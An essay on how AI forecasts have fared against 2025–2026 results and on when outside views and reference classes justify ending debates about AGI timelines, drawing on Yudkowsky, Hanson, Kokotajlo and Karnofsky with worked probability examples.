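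The most publicized AI predictions tend to expect things too early, because people get attention for saying that something enormous is about to happen. A list of such predictions will include few that expected things too late, so its failures are weak evidence for the common claim that AI predictions have always failed. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), from the website AI Forecast Ledger, grades what it calls the loudest public predictions. It seems to support the claim, since it counts only one of five settled forecasts as true, the one about an Olympiad medal. The failures include Geoffrey Hinton's warning that radiologists would soon be obsolete, Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Dario Amodei's that AI would be writing 90 percent of code by then.

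In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of results up to October 2026. He found that the public and superforecasters had underestimated progress most, and AI experts less so. For example, superforecasters had expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annualized revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the companies passed $100 billion in July. Company leaders were the main group that was too optimistic, and what they expected within six months usually took six to 18 months.

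The old failures are still a reason to doubt anyone who confidently names a year for AGI, and to assume later dates than company leaders give. But they no longer justify moving forecasts later as a rule, since doing so in 2022 or 2025 would have made most of them worse.

### Forecasts one year ahead

Forecasters have done best on benchmarks with a clear trend and a deadline about a year away. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the median forecasts for the year from 421 people surveyed at the start of 2025. Many of them were junior AI professionals who expected rapid progress.

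| Quantity at the end of 2025 | Value when people forecast | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics problems | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, fixing software faults | 55%, later 72% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple tasks on a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Annualized revenue of three AI companies | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
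| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The later scores come from OpenAI's model o3, announced during the survey. The benchmark forecasts were fairly good, with errors in both directions. The revenue forecast was too low by almost half, and the forecast of public concern was more than three times too high.

Earlier forecasts also have a mixed record. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers forecast 32 milestones, and Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* rates their overall picture of the next six years as about right. An analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power and in the number of research papers. Forecasters who underestimate benchmark progress therefore don't necessarily underestimate other aspects of AI progress.

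Benchmark tasks also differ greatly from paid work, which is one reason people with late forecasts for AGI have discounted benchmark results. The Remote Labor Index comes closer to paid work by using real freelance projects and measuring how often an AI agent's result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the index in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2, and about 21 percent for both its own Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

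When the index began, there was no trend to extend. A forecaster who drew a straight line from the score of 2.5 percent anyway would have expected a very low score by now. The score's increase weakens the view that AI gets better at tests but stays useless for real jobs. However, a single model accounts for more than half of the gain since 2025, and the best agent still fails on more than half of the projects.

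### Mathematics in 2026

The largest errors concern mathematics. In December 2024, more than a thousand AI researchers estimated when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, and according to Todd, their median answer was about 2054. In August and September 2025, the median expert in LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) gave AI a 10 percent chance of solving or substantially helping to solve one by 2027, 20 percent by 2030 and 60 percent by 2040. As late as the summer of 2026, The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* described the remaining problems as just as far out of reach for AI as for humans.

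In September 2026 an OpenAI model solved one of them, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, in 88 hours. Hundreds of lesser results followed in October. In November the mathematician Levent Alpöge, working with Claude, proved the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers from 1859. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes the volunteers behind the proof checker Lean as having "full confidence" in the proof.

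Just before the proof of the Riemann Hypothesis was announced, the Metaculus forecast for it was about 2035, and in July it had been in the 2040s. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, adds that many users don't keep their forecasts up to date, so their real expectation was probably somewhat earlier. Even so, nobody seems to have expected the proof in 2026. When asked about a 40-day window, Claude gave the proof a probability of 0.05 percent.

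### Wrong class, wrong adjustment, wrong question

Mayland's account of his Millennium Prize forecast shows how a reference class could mislead. Mathematicians had solved one of the seven problems, the Poincaré conjecture, in the 25 years since the prizes began in 2000, which implies about an 18 percent chance of another solution within five years. Mayland objected that the problems are about a hundred years old on average, and one success in a hundred years implies only 5 percent. The choice of starting date changes the forecast more than threefold. The main flaw, however, was that both rates describe human mathematicians, while the question was about machines that could work through far more ideas than any human.

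Mayland's forecast was well above both figures. He gave 40 percent by 2030, while the panel's experts and superforecasters gave about 20. His main reason was that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had said at the start of 2025 that his company might be a year and a half from solving one of the problems. Mayland wasn't sure whether to believe this, but he thought Hassabis knew things outsiders didn't. Another company solved the problem about 20 months after Hassabis spoke.

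Other forecasters had good data but adjusted too little. In August 2025 Todd expected AI to score 32 percent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It scored 40 percent by the end of 2025 and 94 percent by September 2026. Todd explains that progress had sped up in 2024 and he couldn't tell whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the older trend and the faster one. This follows the logic of partial pooling, but he turned out to have given the older years too much weight. He also treated a rise from 2 to 4 percent as small, though on a test where scores tend to double at regular intervals, it is as large a step as a rise from 10 to 20 percent.

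Forecasters also seem to adjust too little to new information. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers for *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. The date by which respondents gave a 50 percent chance of machines outperforming humans at every task was 13 years earlier than in a survey one year before. If a forecast already reflects everything the forecaster knows, later revisions should move the date earlier about as often as later. A long run of revisions toward earlier dates suggests that forecasters gave too much weight to their previous forecasts. Forecasters can also adjust too much. In the week after the Riemann proof, the probability on a betting market that P versus NP, another Millennium problem, would be resolved before 2028 rose from 5 percent to more than 50, which Mowshowitz calls an overreaction.

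Some forecasts went wrong, or will be scored wrongly, because of how the question was worded. The LEAP panel's Millennium question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay institute recognizes the solution, and the institute's rules require at least two years to pass after publication. A proof from September 2026 can't qualify before September 2028, so the question of whether AI would solve a problem by 2027 will resolve to no, although AI has already solved two. Mayland, who noticed the rule and gave 2 percent for 2027, will get an excellent score, while anyone who correctly predicted that AI would solve the problems but missed the rule will get a bad one.

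The Olympiad forecasts could have run into similar trouble. On the page of *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a prediction market about their bet, Christiano pointed out that he and Yudkowsky had sometimes given the deadline as the end of 2025 and sometimes as the 2025 contest. The medal came early enough that the difference hardly mattered, and Christiano conceded. In the 2025 survey, some people forecast low Cybench scores because they thought companies would hide high ones, so their errors were partly about what companies would disclose. The Forecasting Research Institute also had to correct its report *Introducing LEAP*, which had treated answers to a question about what other panelists would conclude as a probability.

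### Patel and Erdil in November 2026

The results in mathematics greatly changed some people's forecasts of AGI. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030.

Patel argues that AI research suits current systems even better than mathematics does, because a proof gives mathematicians only part of the understanding they want, while AI companies are happy with any change that improves a model. The philosopher Toby Ord had objected that AI shows little ability to ask deep questions or open up new fields. Patel answers that AI solved a Millennium problem without that ability. He also cites signs that AI is already doing much of the research. Anthropic reported in September that Claude led more than 26 percent of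 its research and development work, up from under 1 percent in February. At OpenAI, daily spending on coding agents by the heaviest-using tenth of researchers rose from about $1,000 to over $7,000 in one summer.

In the debate that Patel hosted, Erdil, whose median date for full automation is 2040, didn't dispute that AI is improving quickly. He expects that systems in 2027 will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at about human speed. He doubts that better AI researchers, working with a fixed stock of computers and roughly fixed data, could improve AI many times over before the gains ran out. He thinks the evidence for such a feedback loop is too weak to make it likely in the next three years. Epoch AI notes that he also considers benchmarks a poorer guide to AGI than people who forecast earlier dates do.

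Mathematics is a weaker precedent on the point Erdil raises. A computer can check a proof cheaply, but testing an idea for training a large model may take weeks on expensive machines. Patel's evidence about AI use inside the companies is more relevant, though it shows how much they rely on AI, not how much faster their models improve as a result. His conclusion that AI could soon do most well-defined research tasks seems better supported than the date he infers from it.

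### How much the outcomes prove

The four AI results in the 2022 tournament favor the AI experts over the superforecasters, but by how much depends on whether we treat the results as independent. The same advances in language models produced all four, so anyone who underestimated those advances was bound to get every question wrong. If we count the results as a single event, they favor the experts by a factor of only 2 to 4, depending on which question we keep. If we treat them as independent, the superforecasters' probabilities multiply to about 1 in 32,000 and the experts' to about 1 in 500, which favors the experts by a factor of 65. The right factor is presumably between these, and probably nearer the low end.

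Success on such questions is also weak evidence of who is right in the long run. In the tournament, accuracy on the first 38 questions was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of risks to humanity by 2100. In the survey about 2025, those who expected machines to outdo human workers by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later. Patel reports that Christiano, who lost to Yudkowsky on the Olympiad, now gives a one in three chance of superintelligence within a year if nobody slows down (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*).

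The tournament's next AI questions resolve in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that AGI exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1 percent chance, and the AI experts, only five of whom answered, gave it 9 percent. A yes would favor the experts by 9 to 1, but a no would favor the superforecasters by less than 1.1 to 1. The dispute between Kokotajlo and Erdil will produce clearer evidence sooner. If we take their probabilities of an intelligence explosion before 2029 as 50 and 20 percent, an explosion would favor Kokotajlo by 2.5 to 1, and its absence would favor Erdil by 1.6 to 1.

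## When an outside view may end a debate

People sometimes offer an outside view as one estimate to weigh against others, and sometimes use it to declare a discussion over. Yudkowsky calls a remark that does this a "conversation-halter", or in plainer words a conversation-stopper. Whoever makes it treats the gathering of arguments as finished and further argument as a fault. The case for stopping has four premises:

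1. Forecasts from past cases have been more accurate than forecasts from the details.
2. The question at hand is like the ones on which researchers showed this.
3. The proposed reference class is the right one for it.
4. Taking the particulars into account would make the estimate worse.

If all four are true, people should accept the base rate and stop arguing. Hardly anyone states this position in full, but taw came close in 2010, estimating that even a fairly bad reference class is far more reliable than the best inside view one can realistically expect.

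In a passage quoted in *Inside Vs. Outside Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo call it obvious that, given equal skill, an outside view is "much more likely to yield a realistic estimate". The evidence mostly supports this for repeated tasks such as Christmas shopping and building railways. In the same 2005 exchange, Hanson went further and wrote that even a crude outside view is typically a big improvement, citing the success of simple statistical formulas against human intuition.

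Those formulas are weaker support than they seem. In the psychologist Robyn Dawes's work on medical experts, the formula took the experts' own ratings of different aspects of each case and combined them by a fixed rule, so it still used the details of the case. Its success suggests that people are bad at combining details, which is no reason to leave them out.

AGI isn't much like Christmas shopping, and the reference classes that people have proposed for it give conflicting forecasts, so the premises about similarity and the right class are doubtful too. Even if everyone agreed on a class, it wouldn't follow that they should ignore everything else they knew.

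### When details make a forecast worse

A base rate can be more accurate than an inside view and less accurate than a forecast that uses both. Some algebra shows when adding details does harm. Measure the outcome and the forecaster's impression of the case as distances from the class average, scaled so that each has a typical size of 1. Let *r* be the correlation between them. Let *w* be the weight the forecaster gives the impression, from 0 for ignoring it to 1 for taking it at face value. Then

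expected squared error = 1 − 2*wr* + *w*².

Ignoring the details gives an error of 1, and the best weight to give them is *r*. The error returns to 1 when *w* reaches 2*r*, so using the details makes a forecast worse only if they get more than twice the best weight. If *r* is 0.6, even taking the impression at face value beats the base rate, with an error of 0.8. If *r* is 0.2, taking it at face value raises the error to 1.6, while the best weight lowers it only to 0.96. The limit falls below 2*r* if impressions are biased in one direction, as planners' usually are.

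Advice to ignore the details therefore makes most sense when the details predict little and people can't help relying on them. It fits the Christmas shoppers, because detailed plans only made them more optimistic. The thesis students fit less well, since their predictions, though optimistic, were still a good guide to who would take longer. A forecaster should have corrected those predictions for optimism and kept using them.

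In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter*, Yudkowsky imagines an observer with records of well over a hundred student assignments, and of another 121 cases in which picturing the specifics made students more optimistic. A new student had planned to finish the last three assignments 10, 9 and 10 days early, and finished them 1, 1 and 2 days early. For the next one the student plans on 8 days. The observer predicts one day and, when the student protests that this time will be different, offers a bet. (A reader pointed out that the bet might spoil the prediction, since a student who can win money by finishing early has in effect been given a new deadline.)

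Yudkowsky accepts that an observer can reasonably rely on the outside view alone to predict when students will finish their homework. Past data show both when students finish and how unreliable their reasons for expecting to do better are. Nobody has data showing that reasons for expecting AI to differ from past cases are similarly unreliable. Yudkowsky asks how anyone knows that thinking about how a self-improving AI works would make an estimate worse, and his imagined opponent answers by repeating the homework data.

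The limited evidence about AI slightly favors knowing the details. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts, who presumably knew more of them, did better than superforecasters on the four AI results, though not overall. This is too little evidence to show that details help, but it certainly doesn't show that they hurt.

One commenter on Yudkowsky's post suggested collecting past disagreements in which one side had relied on a loose outside view, and checking who was right. Another expected outside views to do steadily worse as new cases became less like the old ones, but worried that both sides would pick examples with hindsight. Defenders of the outside view could claim any successful prediction by finding a reference class that implied it, while opponents could pick the one person in a crowd who had happened to guess correctly. To prevent this, both sides would have to write down what they expected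 before anyone checked the cases. Nobody seems to have carried out the study.

### Hanson's warning about excuses

Yudkowsky's complaint was partly about Hanson. In June 2008, Hanson projected from his growth modes that the economy would soon double every week or two. He then warned that "excess inside viewing" usually continues even after people hear that outside views work better, because an inside view lets them show off what they know. He told readers to expect excuses for why the next transition would be an exception, like those once made for internet companies, and to keep "a wary open mind".

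Yudkowsky found the argument from growth figures interesting but didn't accept it. He objected to the warning, which implied that other arguments would only make the estimate worse and that anyone who offered one was giving in to vanity.

Hanson called this unfair because he had spent more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments, had kept debating them long after that post, and had mainly disputed whether Yudkowsky's abstractions were sound. Yudkowsky conceded that Hanson didn't usually try to end the conversation, but said that he had done so in that post and that taw had done it more blatantly.

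A commenter then distinguished trying to halt a conversation from predicting that a certain kind of evidence will be weak. Hanson thought Yudkowsky's causal reasoning relied on poorly grounded concepts, so he could say in advance that more of it probably wouldn't change his mind and still welcome the attempt. Hanson explained that by "excess" he had meant relying too much on inside views, and that he didn't object to exploring them. Yudkowsky thought this was little better, because people could discuss his arguments but would lose prestige if they believed them. Another commenter replied that anyone who calls a person's evidence weak makes the same implicit threat.

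The commenters seem right, and their distinction mostly clears Hanson. He had already written in 2008 that he didn't mean outside views trump inside ones, only that they deserve as much attention and tend to be neglected. The warning about excuses is still a poor guide to judging a reply. If people plead an exception whether or not their case is exceptional, the plea alone is no evidence either way. The reasons they give might be evidence, and the only way to find out is to consider them.

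### Plato and Phaecrinon

Yudkowsky first answered Hanson within days of the warning, in a dialogue called *The Outside View's Domain* (Yudkowsky, 2008). It starts from an argument in Plato's *Phaedo*. Waking and sleeping are opposites that come from each other, the argument goes. Life and death are opposites too, so the living must come from the dead, and our souls must exist in the house of Hades. In Yudkowsky's version, Plato has also read the research on outside views. An invented character, Phaecrinon, objects that death and sleep are different things.

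Plato replies that the research warns against pointing out differences, and that software project managers always say their programmers are better than other people's. Phaecrinon answers that Kahneman generalized across cases almost as alike as flips of one coin, while Plato is generalizing between two quite different processes. Because that is another difference, Plato says Phaecrinon has only repeated the mistake.

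Phaecrinon then asks how anything can happen for the first time. Every flying machine before the Wright brothers' had failed, and the engineers who first landed people on the Moon had to know in advance which of countless possible designs would work. Plato concedes that engineers' calculations deserve trust because they have succeeded so often, and says we should use an inside view when the outside view tells us to. Phaecrinon points out that the rule now has a limit, and that he may as well argue for a tighter one, given the poor record of Greek philosophers who reasoned by analogy.

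Phaecrinon and Plato also disagree about the reference class. Phaecrinon suggests a life could be like a candle, which burns down and doesn't relight itself the next day. Plato finds it self-evident that life belongs with cyclical processes. He adds that if we allow arguments about classes, every software manager will choose the class of projects that finished on time.

Both characters have a point. People can only correct a bad comparison by naming a difference, so forbidding this as an inside view would make correction impossible. But if every difference counts, any software manager can dismiss the record of late projects. Phaecrinon relies on common sense to tell good differences from bad ones, which is unlikely to persuade a manager who thinks their project is an exception.

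When good records exist, they offer a way out that the dialogue doesn't mention. A forecaster can check how past projects fared when their managers could have made the same plea. Suppose that 80 of 100 projects finished late and 20 on time:

| What the manager could say | Late projects (80) | On-time projects (20) | Chance of finishing on time |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Our programmers are unusually good" | 60 | 16 | 21% |
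| "We already have a working prototype" | 8 | 15 | 65% |

The boast about programmers hardly changes the base rate of 20 percent, because managers of late projects made it nearly as often. The prototype matters a great deal, and neither side has to decide whether mentioning it is an inside view.

This doesn't work for a difference that no past case had. Nobody can look up how earlier economies grew when machines did their research. People then have to argue about causes. Phaecrinon admits that this is hard, and that it supports a conclusion only when the reasons overwhelmingly favor one side. He still prefers it to trading comparisons, because two people who disagree about a mechanism are at least discussing the same thing and may be able to test it. Yudkowsky gives the last word to Plato, who says that such people may only be coming to agree on something foolish, and that either of two conflicting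 outside views could be more reliable than the best inside view. That is possible, but nobody could act on it without knowing which of the two to believe.

### Claims that nothing like this has happened before

A person can also shut down a debate by saying that AI is unprecedented, so no past case applies. This rules out the other side's evidence before anyone has looked at it, and makes anyone who mentions electricity or farming as a precedent seem to have missed the point.

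People are far too quick to call a case unprecedented, as managers are with their projects. Almost anything is unprecedented if described in enough detail. In a passage that Hanson quoted to Yudkowsky in 2005, Kahneman and Lovallo suggested that people make such claims partly because deliberately neglecting what is special about a problem can look irresponsible.

Even when the claim is true, it supports a wide range of outcomes rather than any particular forecast. In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, the blogger Scott Alexander describes people who move from "we have literally no idea how it could go" to the conclusion that it will be fine. He writes that they reasoned this way for years about when advanced AI would arrive. Someone who had no idea when it would arrive, and so spread the probability evenly over the next ten decades, would give the next decade a 10 percent chance. It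 is just as bad a mistake to conclude from the lack of precedents that disaster is nearly certain.

Kokotajlo heard someone argue that because nobody has seen an AGI takeoff (the period when AI rapidly becomes far more capable), any attempt to understand one must use outside views. He thought this was backwards, because an outside view would work much better if there had been many takeoffs. He is right about takeoffs as a whole, but parts of an unprecedented event can have many precedents. The engineers who planned the first Moon landing knew how each screw and tube would behave. Someone forecasting AGI can likewise look up how long power stations take to build or how often large computing projects run late, and use those figures even though the forecast as a whole has no reference class.

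### Using a base rate as a starting point

Nobody has to choose between obeying a base rate and discarding it. A forecaster can start from it and then adjust for evidence about the case, using odds:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio.

Suppose a forecaster gives superintelligence a 1 percent chance of arriving in a particular decade, or odds of 1 to 99. A comment on *The basic argument for AI safety* suggests that superintelligence is disproportionately likely in decades that have already seen extraordinary progress, and in which a fair number of experts think that progress could soon lead to superintelligence. Say these signs have a 60 percent chance of appearing if superintelligence arrives that decade and a 3 percent chance if it doesn't. The likelihood ratio is 60 divided by 3, or 20, so the odds become 20 to 99 and the probability rises to about 17 percent.

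The base rate still matters here, since the same evidence would have taken someone who started at 50 percent to 95 percent. But with strong enough evidence, it hardly matters. One critic joked that someone taking a strict outside view would deny that Barack Obama was president, because people don't become president. That reasoning gives an excellent forecast for an American picked at random, but one newspaper is enough to overturn it in Obama's case.

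A forecaster can also include distrust of their own reasoning, the best motive for taking an outside view, in the calculation. The 3 percent chance of seeing such signs in a decade that leads to nothing is a guess. Suppose the forecaster admits an even chance that the true figure is 60 percent, the same as in decades that do lead to something. The probability of seeing the signs in an ordinary decade becomes the average of 3 and 60, or 31.5 percent. The likelihood ratio falls from 20 to 1.9, and the forecast from 17 percent to about 2. The doubt removes nearly all of the evidence's effect, much as taw would wish. But the forecaster had to specify what they doubted and how much, so somebody else can argue that the doubt is too great.

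Forecasters can also update too far by counting the same evidence twice. Two independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 20, would raise a probability of 1 percent to 80 percent. If the second sign is mostly a consequence of the first and adds a factor of only 2, the probability rises to 29 percent. Rising benchmark scores, rising revenue and worried experts all partly reflect the same improvement in AI models, so a forecaster who multiplies their likelihood ratios as if they were independent will be far too confident.

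### Who has the burden of proof

Many people respond to forecasts of transformative AI, meaning AI powerful enough to bring about a qualitatively different future, by saying that such a wild claim needs very good arguments. Karnofsky tried to make this reaction precise in *Forecasting transformative AI* (2021). He suggests that when a claim sounds too wild, there is usually a simple way of looking at it that makes it very unlikely. For example, someone's claim that their startup will be the next Google is very unlikely if we consider that there are perhaps millions of startups and hardly any of them end up like Google. The simple view gives a starting probability, and the burden of proof is the evidence needed to get from there to the claim.

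Karnofsky applied this to his own estimate of a 15 to 30 percent chance that this is the most important century in history. There have been between 500 and 50,000 centuries of human life, depending on whom we count as human. If the future is as long as the past, a century picked at random has between a 1 in 1,000 and a 1 in 100,000 chance of being the most important. If civilization lasts for billions of years, the chance is below 1 in 10 million. Karnofsky answered that we live very near the beginning of civilization, and that some century soon may be the one that launches a civilization across the galaxy. He thought 1 in 1,000 was a fair starting point. Moving from there to 15 percent still requires strong evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 176, and moving to 30 percent requires a ratio of about 428.

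His forecasts of when transformative AI will arrive carried a much lighter one. The table compares them with the central estimates for AGI from Davidson's reference classes.

| By the end of | Davidson's starting point | Karnofsky's forecast | Likelihood ratio needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2036 | 8% | 10% (he said "more than") | 1.3 |
| 2060 | 13% | 50% | 6.7 |
| 2100 | 20% | 67% | 8 |

Ratios of 7 or 8 require real evidence, but not extraordinary evidence. A critic who started from a probability of 1 in 1,000 would need extraordinary evidence to accept the same forecasts. The amount of evidence required therefore depends on the reference class, so disputes about the burden of proof are often disputes about which class to use.

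Some of Yudkowsky's commenters thought the burden of proof lay instead with whoever takes the outside view. They saw an outside view as ordinary reasoning that deliberately leaves out some evidence to make up for flaws in human judgment, so anyone who wants to leave evidence out should show that those flaws affect the question at hand. One of them doubted that the research on optimistic planners was very relevant to forecasts of AI. Someone replied that an ideal reasoner would need only probabilities and evidence, not a burden of proof.

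That is true of ideal reasoners, but the commenters' demand is reasonable for everyone else. Anyone who throws away evidence needs a reason that is specific to questions like this one. Karnofsky similarly objects to overly general dismissals, such as refusing to believe anybody who says that their own cause is hugely important. Some people presumably will live in the most important century, and he distrusts any way of reasoning that would reliably lead them to deny it. Rejecting the claim whatever the evidence would be right in every other century, as a defender could point out, but someone who starts at a probability of 1 in 1,000 and updates on the evidence can also be right in the century where it matters.

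### Arguing from past false alarms

The most popular outside view against worrying about AI is a list of earlier worries that supposedly came to nothing. *The doomers were right*, an essay that disputes the argument, gives a typical version. People feared that television would destroy reading, that coffee shops would destroy the social order and that machines would put textile workers out of work, and Socrates thought that books would ruin people's memories. On this argument, the world thrived anyway, so we should be wary of anyone who raises an alarm about a new technology. The list is inaccurate, because machines did put many hand weavers out of work.

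Alexander has puzzled over the shortest form of the argument, in which someone mentions a single false alarm, often the one about coffee, and concludes that AI will be safe. He replies that people have also worried about things that did happen, and that they were slow to worry about tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin, which did enormous harm. Anyone using false alarms as a base rate would have to show that they are more common than ignored dangers, and Alexander doubts that anyone has done so or perhaps could.

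How someone finds an example also affects how much evidence it provides. Alexander compares citing a past false alarm to arguing that Russia will win its war with Ukraine because it has good tanks. If a hundred such factors matter, each side will be ahead on some of them, so anyone who looks for a Russian advantage will find one whether or not Russia is going to win. Likewise, anyone who searches history for a false alarm will find one whether AI is dangerous or safe, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the example should not change anyone's mind. An alarm chosen at random would provide some evidence about how often alarms are false, but only a little, because it is one case.

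Alexander noticed that people on his own side argue the same way. The computer scientist Stuart Russell likes to recall that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of a nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. The example proves that a confident expert can be wrong about what is impossible. That refutes the view that superintelligence is certainly impossible, but it is almost no evidence against the view that it is unlikely.

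People who say that human-level AI has been called imminent many times are mostly counting one episode. Karnofsky cites a review of past AI forecasts that found one major wave of overconfidence about human-level AI, from 1956 to 1973. After that, few experts spoke of it as a medium-term prospect. The enthusiasm of the early 1980s was mainly about commercial programs for narrow tasks.

The list now includes recent warnings. *Extraordinary Claims Require Extraordinary Evidence*, an essay from 2025, recalls the open letter of March 2023 that asked AI developers to pause for six months. The essay says the pause never happened, "but nothing bad happened either". Two years without a disaster are some evidence against the view of anyone who expected one in that time. But suppose worried people had put the chance of a disaster in those two years at 5 percent and their critics had put it at zero.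 The absence of a disaster would then favor the critics by only 1 to 0.95. Most of the worry was about systems more capable than any that existed in 2025, so those years couldn't test it.

### Whether to drop the term

Kokotajlo found people using "outside view" for half a dozen different practices, and in 2021 he proposed that everyone stop using both that term and "inside view". He wanted people to name the practice they were using, such as extending a trend, deferring to the markets or making a wild guess. He didn't object to the practices themselves, but he thought the phrase had come to hide people's reliance on intuition. Many people believed that a good forecast mixed outside and inside views, with weights chosen by feel, and that forecasting research supported this. Kokotajlo thought such a mixture was better than intuition alone, but he could find no evidence that dividing methods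 into those two groups worked better than dividing them in some other way.

Garfinkel replied that he had rarely met this confusion. When people he knew mentioned an outside view, they usually said what they were extrapolating or whom they were deferring to, and he could ask if they didn't. He thought most of the practices draw on statistics or a class of cases without building a causal model. Even distrust of strange claims fits this description. If a stranger hands you a flyer saying that the government is hoarding entangled particles that cure cancer, you can reject it without knowing any physics, because nearly all such flyers are wrong. If people relied on outside views too much, Garfinkel said, Kokotajlo should argue against that directly. He would be happy if people dropped only the word "the" and said "an outside view".

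Garfinkel also gave an example in which he thought people had used outside views too little. Some had argued that AI reached insect-level intelligence just as computers reached the power of an insect's brain, so human-level AI should arrive at about the time computers match a human brain. Garfinkel pointed out that the roboticist Hans Moravec had attributed insect-like intelligence to the machines of around 1990, and Nick Bostrom had attributed it to those of the 1970s. Clever people have a poor record when they judge that an AI system matches an insect. Another commenter thought Bostrom was only joking, and Garfinkel agreed that careful measurements would make the old cases less relevant. Garfinkel used this small reference class well, because he offered it as grounds for suspicion and said what would remove the suspicion.

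Yudkowsky doubted that banning the term would work. He predicted that people would call everything "reference class forecasting", pick a class that gave the answer they wanted, and keep putting the burden of proof on anyone who disagreed. This seems likely, and it suggests that the borrowed authority does more harm than the word itself. Kokotajlo's advice is most valuable when someone is trying to close a discussion. The experiments that might justify closing it are about records of similar tasks. Someone who says "on the outside view" but means that the idea sounds like science fiction can't cite those experiments, and asking which method they used will make this clear.

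### Conditions for stopping

Yudkowsky himself accepts ending a debate when repeated experiments have settled the exact question, or when the other person started from something improbable and offered no positive evidence for it. He also accepts stopping for lack of time, as long as people give that as the reason and don't claim that the arguments are finished.

One of his commenters worked out when an outside view makes further inquiry pointless. Let *q* be the probability that the process behind the new case is of the same kind as before, and *p* the probability that the circumstances are within the range that the past cases covered. If both conditions hold, the outcome should fall within the range of past outcomes. If the two are independent, the outside view supports that range with probability *pq* and gives no guidance on the remaining probability. For a student's next assignment, *p*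 and *q* might each be 95 percent, which leaves about 10 percent unaccounted for. Someone who put each at 50 percent for AGI would have 75 percent unaccounted for and would need another way to think about it.

Further inquiry is also useful if it could change *p* or *q*. Learning that the student has broken a wrist, or that the assignment is three times the usual length, should reopen the question at once. Putting this together with the evidence about details, and with the cost of going on, gives four conditions for a justified stop:

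| Condition | Homework deadline | Rail project | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many finished cases that both sides would group with this one | Yes, the student's own assignments | Yes, finished rail projects | No |
| Evidence that people who weigh the details do worse | Yes, for detailed plans | Partly | None |
| No known fact that could set this case apart | Usually | Depends on the project | No, since AI may take over the research |
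| More argument would cost more than it is likely to gain | Yes | Often, once the budget is due | No |

Yudkowsky warned Hanson in 2005 against lists like this. He argued that people without a good sense of what makes a class obvious will find a chance to deceive themselves at every item. The condition about facts that set a case apart is open to abuse, because a software manager can always name such a fact. The other conditions are harder to fudge, because anyone can check how many finished cases there are and whether a study has shown that considering details makes forecasts worse.

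The homework deadline meets all four conditions, so the observer can ignore any reasons given for why this time will be different. This carries a small risk of missing a valid reason, such as a broken wrist.

A rail project is an intermediate case. Finance ministries have good records of cost overruns and good reason to distrust promoters who say their line is special, so an official can refuse to reopen the size of the uplift whenever a promoter complains. But the official still needs engineers to debate tunnels and soil, because the uplift only corrects the estimate they produce. If a promoter has already built half the line at the forecast cost, that is equivalent to a working prototype, and the official should hear their argument.

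AGI meets none of the conditions, so no outside view proposed so far justifies ending the debate over when it will arrive or what will follow. There are no finished cases, the rival reference classes give forecasts that differ by decades, and nobody has shown that thinking about how AI works makes forecasts of it worse. The stakes are also high enough that a small improvement in the forecast would be worth a lot of argument.

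People may still have good reason to tire of arguing about which class AGI belongs to. One of Yudkowsky's readers remarked that such arguments are about how to represent one's own ignorance, and are close to the ideal case for dropping the subject until better data come in. Another compared the problem to face recognition. If a new photograph falls in the middle of a large cluster of pictures of Jack, the program can identify it as Jack. If it falls equally close to Susan, Laura and Katherine, the program needs more pictures, and picking a name at random would be silly. Stopping for this reason leaves the question open and doesn't mean that either side has won.

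Some narrower questions about AI are much closer to the homework case. A reader of the dialogue distinguished how powerful AI can become from how much progress a particular small team will make toward it. Thousands of small teams have tried to do something very ambitious, and nearly all of them have achieved little. If a founder promises that a small team will build AGI by next summer, it is reasonable to start from that record and ask to see a prototype.
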